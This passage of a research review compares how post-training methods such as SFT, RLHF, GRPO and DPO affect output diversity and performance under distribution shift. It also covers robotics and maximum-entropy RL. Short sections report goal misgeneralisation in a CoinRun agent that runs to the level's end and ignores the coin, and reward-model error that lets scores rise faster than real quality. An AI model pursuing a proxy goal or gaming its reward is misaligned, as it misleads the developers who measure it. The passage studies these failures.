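|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None beyond the original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
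| 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70B | None beyond the original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

GRPO improved quality but cut the number of distinct answers from the 8B model by 61%, whereas DARLING increased both. The diversity result may overstate DARLING's advantage, because its classifier was trained on the same human judgements as the one NoveltyBench uses. That overlap doesn't affect the win rates. Li and colleagues think quality rose because more varied attempts helped the model find better answers during training.

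Rewarding variety without regard to quality is riskier. Song and colleagues gave a bonus to final answers that had rarely appeared before. The bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test results, possibly because it also encouraged repeated wrong answers. Versions that could also penalise overused answers did better.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that gives a diversity reward only to answers above a quality threshold, set separately for each prompt. Each attempt also begins with an instruction such as "You are role 3", so the model learns a different style of answer for each number. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. The 40 shades came from prompts with different role numbers, so they don't measure diversity for one unchanged prompt. Without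 a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which suits factual questions. The trained model's average score on seven general benchmarks also rose by 10.3 points.

Most of these studies test diversity and quality without deliberately shifting the distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a shift when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with one reward model, then tested it on different prompts with another. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO, and MARA modifies its rewards. The two reward columns use different scales.

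| Training | Reward in training | Reward on shifted test | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored slightly below RLOO on the training reward but above it on the shifted test. The forward-KL version's lead on that test was about twice its standard error, while the reverse-KL version's lead could be due to chance. Neither version had higher embedding diversity than the base model, so the better test score didn't depend on restoring the variety in meaning that training had removed.

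## How reward-trained models perform under distribution shift

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of how SFT and RLHF affect both output diversity and performance under distribution shift. Later studies have covered more training methods and examined whether reinforcement learning (RL) itself explains the better OOD scores.

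### Reddit posts, news articles and instructions

Kirk and colleagues used LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023. For summarisation, they fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested performance under distribution shift on summarising news articles.

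The instruction-following experiments used existing models that other researchers had trained in much the same way. One out-of-distribution test, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several other datasets. The other has instructions with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

They also tested best-of-16, which samples 16 answers from the SFT model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-16 uses the reward model but involves no RL, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of RL. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and each model's score is the share of comparisons its answers won.

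| OOD test | Ranking by OOD score | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Instructions with several steps | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF scored higher than SFT on every out-of-distribution test, but its generalisation gap was clearly smaller only on the hardest shift. Direct comparisons were slightly more favourable to RLHF. Its win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 points from the in-distribution instructions to AlpacaEval.

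The RLHF model's advantage on news articles may depend on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summary above the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's summary above it 8% of the time. Human judges gave both models a win rate of 30%. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it provides no evidence that people would also favour the RLHF model.

### Lower diversity and the KL penalty

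RLHF greatly reduced the diversity of summaries generated for the same post. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT models of five sizes, sampling 16 summaries per post. In the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, embedding distance fell from 0.45 after SFT to 0.06 after RLHF, and the adjusted n-gram score fell from 0.79 to 0.07. LLaMA showed the same pattern on both measures. Diversity among summaries of different posts fell much less.

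The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts better. So RLHF's clearest advantage under shift and its clearest loss of diversity come from different tasks. On news articles, the RLHF model scored higher than the SFT model despite its lower diversity, so by GPT-4's judgement the loss did not outweigh the other effects of training.

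The researchers then tried to restore diversity by increasing the KL penalty, but this lowered both the scores and the diversity of summaries for a single post. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, since a larger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The cause is therefore probably in the training process and not in the objective.

### Five ways to train on preferences

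*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five training methods on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the model generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers. DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while KTO uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO trains in a single stage, combining SFT on the preferred answer with a penalty that makes the rejected answer less likely.

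The table gives Llama's win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by a language model. Every method in the first seven rows used only Reddit data after pretraining, and the five preference methods all started with SFT on Reddit posts.

| Training | Reddit (source) | News (target) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
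| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| SFT on a teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |
| SFT and DPO on a teacher's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO, GRPO and PPO raised the score on news, the target domain, by 22 to 24 points over SFT and ended within two points of each other. The gaps between their source and target scores differ because DPO also gained 30 points on Reddit posts, the source domain, while GRPO gained three and PPO lost 15. Their conclusion that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO avoids this is supported by the gaps but not by the target scores. The three methods would be about equally useful for news summaries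 alone, and DPO would be best for someone who wanted both kinds.

In OLMo, how GRPO compared with DPO depended on the SFT data. After SFT on Reddit posts alone, GRPO had a larger gap (8.3 vs. 1.0 points) and a slightly higher news score (42.8% vs. 40.1%). When the SFT data included news articles, GRPO had a smaller gap but a lower news score. After SFT on news articles alone, for example, DPO scored 91.0% on Reddit posts and 60.4% on news, while GRPO scored 68.1% and 52.1%.

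The researchers also tested two other shifts. In one, models trained on answers to engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, and the gaps were mostly small. In the other, models trained on preferences about cybercrime prompts were tested on prompts about violence. The model trained using GRPO, with a reward model trained on the cybercrime preferences, gave safe answers to only 43.9% of cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of violence prompts. These scores are weak evidence about transfer because the model had learned little safe behaviour to transfer.

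### The best scores and the least variety

The last two rows of the table use pseudo-labelling. A larger teacher model writes summaries of the news articles, and training treats each as preferred to the original human summary. Pseudo-labelling gave the highest scores on news but the lowest diversity. Diversity, measured by embedding distance, was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit posts, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, and 0.07–0.08 after offline training on pseudo-labels. PPO and GRPO kept more diversity with pseudo-labels, at 0.22 and 0.25.

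About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries also used template phrases such as "The article discusses" and "The author argues", close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%. The rate was about 0.2% for the model trained on Reddit data. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect this repetition, so the win rate doesn't penalise it.

Pseudo-labelling is a form of distillation, and the fall in diversity resembles the one after SFT on two teachers' text in Olmo 3. It also trains the model on the target domain, so news articles are no longer unfamiliar. To measure how much the domain contributed, Karouzos and colleagues had the teacher summarise Reddit posts instead. With DPO, the news score was 62.9%, compared with 78.5% for teacher-written news summaries and 58.1% for the original Reddit data. Most of the gain came from seeing the target domain, and a tenth of the teacher's data was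 enough to achieve nearly all of the gain.

### Does SFT memorise and RL generalise?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the popular claim that, on reasoning tasks, models memorise their training data under SFT but learn rules that carry over to new conditions under RL. They gave an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 some initial SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

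One task is a card game in which the model must use the values of four cards to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. In the other task, the model navigates through a city, training with compass directions and then having to use "left" and "right". Both tasks have a text version and an image version. Two further tests change the images, from black to red cards and from New York to other cities.

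| OOD test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, new values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved all six scores and further SFT lowered them all. But RL did not always narrow the generalisation gap. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) also lists ID gains for the four tests with new rules, and in three of them RL raised the ID score by more than the OOD score. In the image version of the card game, the ID score rose by 27.4 points and the OOD score by 3.0, so the gap grew by about 24 points.

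### RL as a repair for too much SFT

Jin and colleagues argue that this comparison of SFT and RL starts too late in training. They saved checkpoints throughout SFT and ran RL from many of them. During SFT on the card game, Llama's OOD accuracy peaked early, at checkpoint 140, then declined while its ID accuracy kept rising. RL from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200 recovered some of the lost OOD accuracy, but generally did not raise it above the early peak.

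They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B and GRPO. These are seven of the 16 checkpoints:

| SFT checkpoint | ID before RL | ID after RL | OOD before RL | OOD after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 20.6% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 47.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 63.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 60.3% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
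| 1,500 | 61.1% | 67.5% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 73.1% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise or lower out-of-distribution accuracy, depending on the checkpoint it starts from. Accuracy rose when RL started from any of the eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100, and fell when it started from any of the other eight. Starting from checkpoint 1,500, RL raised in-distribution accuracy by six points but almost halved out-of-distribution accuracy. Each accuracy comes from 234 problems, so a three-point difference is only seven problems, and the pattern across checkpoints is more convincing than any single difference.

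Jin and colleagues suggest that RL needs a balanced mix of successes and failures to learn from. In the Llama experiment, RL helped when the model already solved roughly 40–80% of in-distribution problems. The Qwen results don't fit that range, since RL helped at 32% and did harm at 61–68%.

The comparison with the early peak also somewhat favours SFT, because the researchers found the peak by looking at the OOD scores. A developer without OOD data would not know when to stop training, since the ID scores were still improving.

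A broader test gave a similar result. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on worked reasoning examples (SFT), then ran RL on mathematics problems. The model's average score on six OOD benchmarks, including science questions, instruction following and safety, fell from 55.3% to 51.1% after SFT and recovered to 54.6% after RL. The average was highest before any SFT, so SFT produced no early improvement that further training could reverse.

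Running RL directly on the same model, without SFT first, caused some OOD scores to collapse. After 400 steps, the model's safety score had fallen from 74.5% to 6.5% and its score on GPQA's science questions from 33.9% to 15.2%, while its scores on three mathematics competitions had risen slightly. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score about 25%, so the scoring program probably could not read many of the model's answers. In this single run, reward optimisation clearly did much more harm outside the training domain than within it.

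### What explains the gains

Several differences between SFT and RL could explain why RL often does better under distribution shift, including the variety of the training prompts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The Sokoban instructions always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but used other names, such as numbers, in the OOD test.

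SFT models scored almost zero when the moves had new names. To find out why, Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones, and the models then did nearly as well as on familiar prompts. They could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. When the researchers used different random words for the moves in each training example, the SFT models followed new instructions well, and their in-distribution accuracy changed little.

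Varied prompts did not prepare the models for harder puzzles, but adding worked reasoning to the examples helped considerably. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded RL on these tasks. This result still depended on RL, because the worked reasoning came from a model that the researchers had first trained on each task with RL. It shows that SFT can pass on what a model has learned through RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data, and filters the SFT examples to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

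Another possible explanation is that online RL trains on the model's own answers, which change as the model changes. Karouzos and colleagues explain GRPO's small gap this way. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) applies the same idea to SFT by sampling possible next tokens from the model and rewarding those that match the example, and it reports better generalisation. But in the Llama summarisation results, DPO, which trained on fixed answers, reached almost the same target score as GRPO. Training on the model's own answers may limit specialisation without improving OOD performance.

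RL also often uses information that SFT lacks. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the reward model was trained on 64,000 human comparisons that the SFT model was not trained on. Best-of-16 used the same reward model without RL and did better than RLHF on news articles, so the reward model could account for all of RLHF's advantage over SFT on those articles. It can't account for all of the advantage on the multi-step instructions, where RLHF did better than best-of-16.

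In the card game, a program checked each answer and the model could then revise it. Chu and colleagues found that RL improved out-of-distribution accuracy by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.5 points with one. Much of the gain therefore depended on feedback and repeated attempts.

How well RL works also depends on the model it starts from. Chu and colleagues found that RL failed on the card game without initial SFT, because the base model's answers were too disorganised to score, and that RL could not restore OOD performance after excessive SFT. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) proposes that SFT on more varied solutions gives a model some chance of solving more problems, and that RL can then reinforce those successes.

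These results suggest that the main explanation is the data, the feedback and the starting model rather than RL itself. RL may still have an advantage, particularly on large shifts, but no study here isolates it. That would require giving SFT and RL the same prompts, information and starting model, and choosing the best checkpoint of each in the same way.

### When the reward model misjudges answers

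A reward model is also trained, so it can do worse on unfamiliar prompts or answers. On pairs of summaries, the reward model used by Kirk and colleagues agreed with human preferences 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles. People also agree with each other less often about news summaries (about 66%, compared with 70% for Reddit), so the drop may not mean that the reward model is worse at judging news summaries.

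That test used existing summaries, whereas training searches for answers that score highly, including ones unlike any the reward model has seen. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest of 16 random draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best-scoring answer gives

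$$\text{gain in score} = 1.77\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{gain in quality} = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

If the reward model's error is as large as the variation in quality ($\sigma = 1$), the score rises by 2.50 and quality by 1.25. If distribution shift doubles the error, the score rises by 3.95 but quality by only 0.79. Judged by its reward, the model would seem to do better under the shift, even though quality improves less. Consistent errors are worse than random ones. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, training could make answers longer and less useful.

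The models that judge the final test can make similar mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues read answers to the cooking questions and found that models trained on engineering answers treated cooking as a problem of heat and fat. The standard judge still rated these answers as helpful. A second judge, told to penalise answers in the wrong style, lowered the engineering-trained DPO model's win rate from 61.5% to 57.6% and raised the pseudo-labelled model's from 75.5% to 79.0%. The small gaps on this task were therefore partly due to the standard judge.

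### When a reward fits two goals

Even a perfectly accurate reward may not determine what a model learns to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

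When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable under new conditions but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. An agent that fell into a pit would instead show a failure of capability, and a low average reward could come from either failure. The agent also touches some coins by accident on its way to the end, so the researchers measured how often it would hit an invisible coin as a baseline.

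More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

CoinRun shows that a model can learn the wrong goal and still earn a high reward in training, and that more training on the same levels wouldn't reveal that the goal is wrong. It doesn't show that reward optimisation is less robust than other training, because the right-hand end of the level is a spurious feature, like the grass behind the cow, and supervised training can also teach a model to rely on such features.

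### Better on one kind of prompt, worse on another

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which RL on one kind of prompt destroys performance on another. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small model, two behaviours. As "Alice", it answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. As "Bob", it does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels. After SFT, the model behaved as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

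The researchers then ran RL on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Only behaving as Alice earned that reward, so the model soon behaved as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The model was still able to answer the B questions, but training had removed the behaviour it needed to answer them. RL on questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

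In another version, the labels were years, and each behaviour was to answer questions labelled up to a certain year and refuse later ones. RL on questions labelled 2025, and then on those labelled 2026, raised accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Regular training on recent data would therefore not have fixed the refusals before they affected new users.

Barzdukas and colleagues stress that the set-up is artificial, since they themselves put the two behaviours into the model. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary training causes one. In a test where 90% of the questions had label A, the model's average accuracy would rise from 40% to about 57% despite the refusals.

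## Whether diverse behaviour helps under new conditions

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which reward training removed the one behaviour that a second kind of prompt required. Keeping that behaviour would have prevented the resulting failure. In general, whether spare behaviours help depends on how well they work after a shift and whether the system can tell which one to use.

### Three strategies against one

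Suppose a system has three strategies for a task, and after a shift each works with probability 0.5, independently of the others. All three fail with probability $0.5^3 = 0.125$, so at least one works with probability 0.875, compared with 0.7 for a system whose single specialised strategy works with that probability after the shift.

| System | Chance of success after the shift |
|---|---|
| One specialised strategy | 0.7 |
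| Three strategies, always choosing one that works if any does | 0.875 |
| Three strategies, choosing at random | 0.5 |
| Three strategies that succeed or fail together | 0.5 |

Diversity therefore helps only if the strategies fail independently, the alternatives are competent, and the system has a signal for choosing between them. None of these has to hold perfectly. Weakening one at a time shows where the specialised strategy becomes the better choice:

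- If the three strategies share the same fate in a fraction $c$ of cases and are independent in the rest, the chance of success is $0.875 - 0.375c$. This beats 0.7 only if $c$ is below about 47%.
- If each strategy works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-p)^3$, which beats 0.7 only if $p$ is above about 33%.
- If the system picks correctly in a fraction $s$ of cases and at random in the rest, the chance of success is $0.5 + 0.375s$, so $s$ has to be above about 53%.

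The signal can be an instruction, a program that checks answers, or a comparison with known data. The ensemble of pruned image classifiers, for example, matched each batch of images to a training set. The signal can also come from trying the strategies in turn, if a failed attempt does no lasting harm.

### A robot with thousands of gaits

The best-known example of diverse behaviour helping comes from robotics. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a stored map of different ways to walk, which it could search after it was damaged.

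A program made the map in advance by simulating millions of gaits. It described each gait by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, with five possible values per leg, which allows $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. It kept the fastest gait it found for each combination, and the finished map held about 13,000 gaits. A gait that hardly uses the middle left leg therefore stays in the map even if many gaits with other combinations are faster.

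When the robot's speed drops, it searches the map in a loop:

1. It selects a gait, balancing high predicted speed against the value of testing something uncertain.
2. It walks with that gait and measures its speed.
3. It updates the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones.
4. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The third step makes the search quick, because one bad result can rule out a whole family of gaits. The robot never has to work out what is broken. These are median walking speeds in metres per second, compared with a standard gait designed by hand:

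| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

After damage, the search typically took about a minute and eight trials. It needed the alternatives stored in the map. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard search without the map, directly over the 36 numbers that define a gait, it found no gait that worked. The table alone doesn't show whether the robot needed the map or only the chance to experiment, because the standard gait had no way to adapt.

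The task also suits diverse behaviour unusually well. If one leg is damaged, gaits that barely use it still work, and the robot can measure its own speed within seconds.

### Five policies and one trial each

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, used reinforcement learning to obtain distinct policies (trained rules for choosing actions) from a single training environment. One network holds all the policies, and a number $z$ tells it which to follow. The reward at each step is

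$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that a second network assigns to the correct policy from the current state $s$ alone. With five equally common policies, $p(z)$ is 1/5. If the second network can only guess, the bonus is zero, and if it is certain and correct, the bonus is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, before scaling by $\alpha$. The bracketed condition applies the bonus only if the policy's total reward $R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best known total, $R^*$, so a policy can't earn it by behaving differently but performing badly.

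Kumar and colleagues prove that this approach works when a change to the environment meets two requirements. The best policy for the new environment must have been nearly optimal in the old one, and it must behave the same way in both. An obstacle that closes the shortest path but leaves a slightly longer one open meets both requirements. The proof assumes enough policies to cover every near-optimal solution, while the main experiments used five.

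In those experiments, simulated walking robots met an obstacle, a sudden force on a joint, or failed motors. Each policy had one trial, and the researchers kept the policy that earned the highest reward. Five policies trained with the diversity bonus were at least as robust as five trained without it in every setting, and often more robust. Since both sets had five trials, the difference came from making the policies distinct. Policies trained to differ from one another, without any task reward, solved the task only occasionally.

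Kumar and colleagues also report each policy's reward for a simulated robot under forces of increasing strength. The table compares three ways to use the five policies. Values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy that was best in training | Random choice (average of five) | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −91 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −92 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −528 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −709 | −284 |
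| 700 | −914 | −1,088 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,292 | −1,238 |

Choosing a policy at random was worse, at every force, than keeping the one that was best in training. At a force of 500, choosing the best of the five policies, which had done worst in training, more than halved the loss. At 900, all five did badly, so choosing the best one gained almost nothing.

### A guarantee for randomised behaviour

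Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for being unpredictable as well as successful. Its objective is

$$J(\pi; p, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $p$ describes how the environment responds to actions, $T$ is the number of steps, $H$ is entropy and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The resulting policy chooses randomly among good actions and has no signal for picking the right one. This can still help in the worst case. Suppose an opponent who knows the policy can block one of three equally good routes. A policy that always takes the same route always fails, while one that picks a route at random gets through two times in three.

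In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) turned this intuition into two theorems, with $\alpha$ set to 1. The first covers changes to the reward. Because the average of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy, the objective equals the average of

$$r(s,a) - \ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

Eysenbach and Levine prove that this is the least favourable reward within a certain set of altered rewards, so maximising the objective maximises the policy's worst result over that set. This reward adds least to the actions the policy takes most often. If a policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the added terms are 0.11 and 2.30.

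The second theorem covers changes in how the environment responds, such as a heavier object or a new obstacle. It requires training on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s_t,a_t) + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t),$$

whose logarithm penalises very low rewards heavily. The policy's worst result then satisfies

$$\min_{\tilde p} J(\pi;\tilde p,r) \;\ge\; T\,e^{J(\pi;p,\bar r)},$$

where $\tilde p$ ranges over environments within a certain distance of the original. That distance is at least the policy's total action entropy over the $T$ steps, so more random behaviour extends the guarantee to larger changes. The limit applies to the average change, which allows a large change in a few places or small changes in many.

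The guarantee applies to the original reward $r$ only if training used the pessimistic version, which can be hard to calculate without a good model of the environment. The bound may also be well below what the policy achieves. In simulations, only policies with a large entropy weight were clearly more robust. In one task, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole that the researchers had moved. When they moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, the maximum-entropy policy succeeded and the standard one failed. Both policies succeeded after smaller moves and failed after larger ones.

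Adding random noise to a standard policy was not an adequate substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the noise helped the policy get round a new obstacle but also sent it into heavily penalised areas. The maximum-entropy policy acted predictably near those areas and more randomly where there was room.

The same distinction matters for language models. The usual KL-penalised objective would be a maximum-entropy objective if its reference model gave every answer the same probability, but such a model would write random text. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that when RLVR simply rewards entropy, the model often writes incoherent text and performs poorly on many tasks. Methods that kept entropy at a moderate level still scored well below a method that also controlled how entropy changed during training.

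### Varied routes in a language-model agent

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*. They changed how varied a language model's successful behaviour was, then changed the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the model explores through text. They compared GiGPO, a version of GRPO for tasks with many steps, with their own method, TJPO, which also rewards varied routes.

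TJPO describes each attempt by the share of its moves that go to each location, then rewards the attempt for its average distance from the others. A shared bonus for the whole group would cancel out, because this kind of training subtracts the group's average reward. When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the GiGPO model took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the TJPO model used three routes. All eight attempts by each model succeeded.

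To test robustness, Fu and colleagues chose 15 tasks that the model could complete by fetching an object from either of two kinds of location. They ruled out each kind in turn, either by telling the model to avoid it or by making it unavailable without warning.

| Training | Ordinary tasks | Told to avoid a location | Location unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 99.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| TJPO | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

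TJPO raised OOD success by 7.5 points when locations were unavailable and lowered success on the ordinary tasks by 1.7 points, which narrowed the generalisation gap from about 21 points to 12. Varied routes alone can't explain this gain. Each location was unavailable in half of the cases, so a model that never changed its plan would succeed about half the time, whether it always took the same route or picked one at random. Both models did much better than that, so they must often have switched after finding a location unavailable, and the TJPO model probably switched more reliably.

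The researchers chose tasks with a known alternative, and a closed location is an obvious signal to try it. The result therefore shows that diversity can help when conditions favour it. The size of the gain is uncertain because the result comes from 30 altered cases and one training run per method.

Variety in the training data is different from variety in behaviour. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied how many kinds of context a model saw each fact in during pretraining. For some data structures, a model trained with very little variety never recovered its out-of-distribution accuracy, however long training continued. Such a model could still give the same answer every time it was asked a given question.

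### Better results with less variety

Several models with less varied output have done better under shift. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments, RLHF cut diversity but raised scores on news articles, and training on a teacher's pseudo-labels later produced the highest news scores with the least diversity.

Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, also found no benefit from higher entropy in a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Shen prepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B for reinforcement learning on geometry problems in three ways. Two used SFT on a larger model's correct solutions. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The distilled model began reinforcement learning with roughly five to eight times the entropy of the SFT models and still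 had higher entropy near the end.

The OOD test was MathVista, a set of 1,000 problems that combine mathematics with images. After reinforcement learning, the distilled model got 68.0% right on the first answer, and the SFT models got 68.3% and 70.6%. The model with the highest score also gave the least varied answers. With 16 attempts at each problem, each of the three models solved about 89% of the problems.

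This is weaker evidence against diversity than it appears. The models all averaged about 2.5 different final answers in 16 attempts on MathVista, so higher entropy in training barely changed the variety of answers there. The best model also came from an SFT recipe that Shen had chosen for its MathVista score, and a lead of 2.6 points on 1,000 problems could be partly chance. The length of SFT mattered more. Before any reinforcement learning, doubling SFT from 100 to 200 steps lowered the MathVista score from 70.7% to 59.1%.

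These results fit the three-strategy example. A more accurate model can do better when it gives a single answer, because the reader doesn't benefit from alternatives it never gave. Some of the diversity lost in training also consists of mistakes, as in Olmo 3.

### Can a prompt restore lost variety?

A model that gives similar answers by default might still give different ones on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with everyday questions that have two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each answer reflects one side of a cultural value.

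The study trained models to favour one side of a value and then measured three things on new questions. Default behaviour is which answer a model gives to a neutral prompt. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows an instruction to take either side. Recognition is the share on which it can identify which answer matches each side. The results are averages over 12 versions of Llama-3.1, one for each side of six values.

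| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about half | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After SFT, instructing the models to take the other side almost never changed which option they selected from a list. Their free-form answers were easier to steer. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, these answers averaged 6.3 before training and 5.1 after it when the instruction opposed the training. The models could often still argue in their own words for a view they no longer selected.

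The last row suggests that SFT had made the other side hard to elicit without erasing it. Dierking and colleagues trained the models further only on questions about which answer matches which side, and steerability returned while the default mostly stayed the same. The recognition questions resembled the steering prompts in wording, which may have helped. In seven of the 12 models, the two answer letters had less than 20% of the probability for the next token, so the test compared two unlikely outputs. But in the five models where the letters had at least half of the probability, steerability still averaged 95%.

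Preference training had similar effects. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time, whether the KL penalty was strong or weak. But steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest. Measuring diversity on neutral prompts would therefore not have revealed a large difference in what the models could still do.

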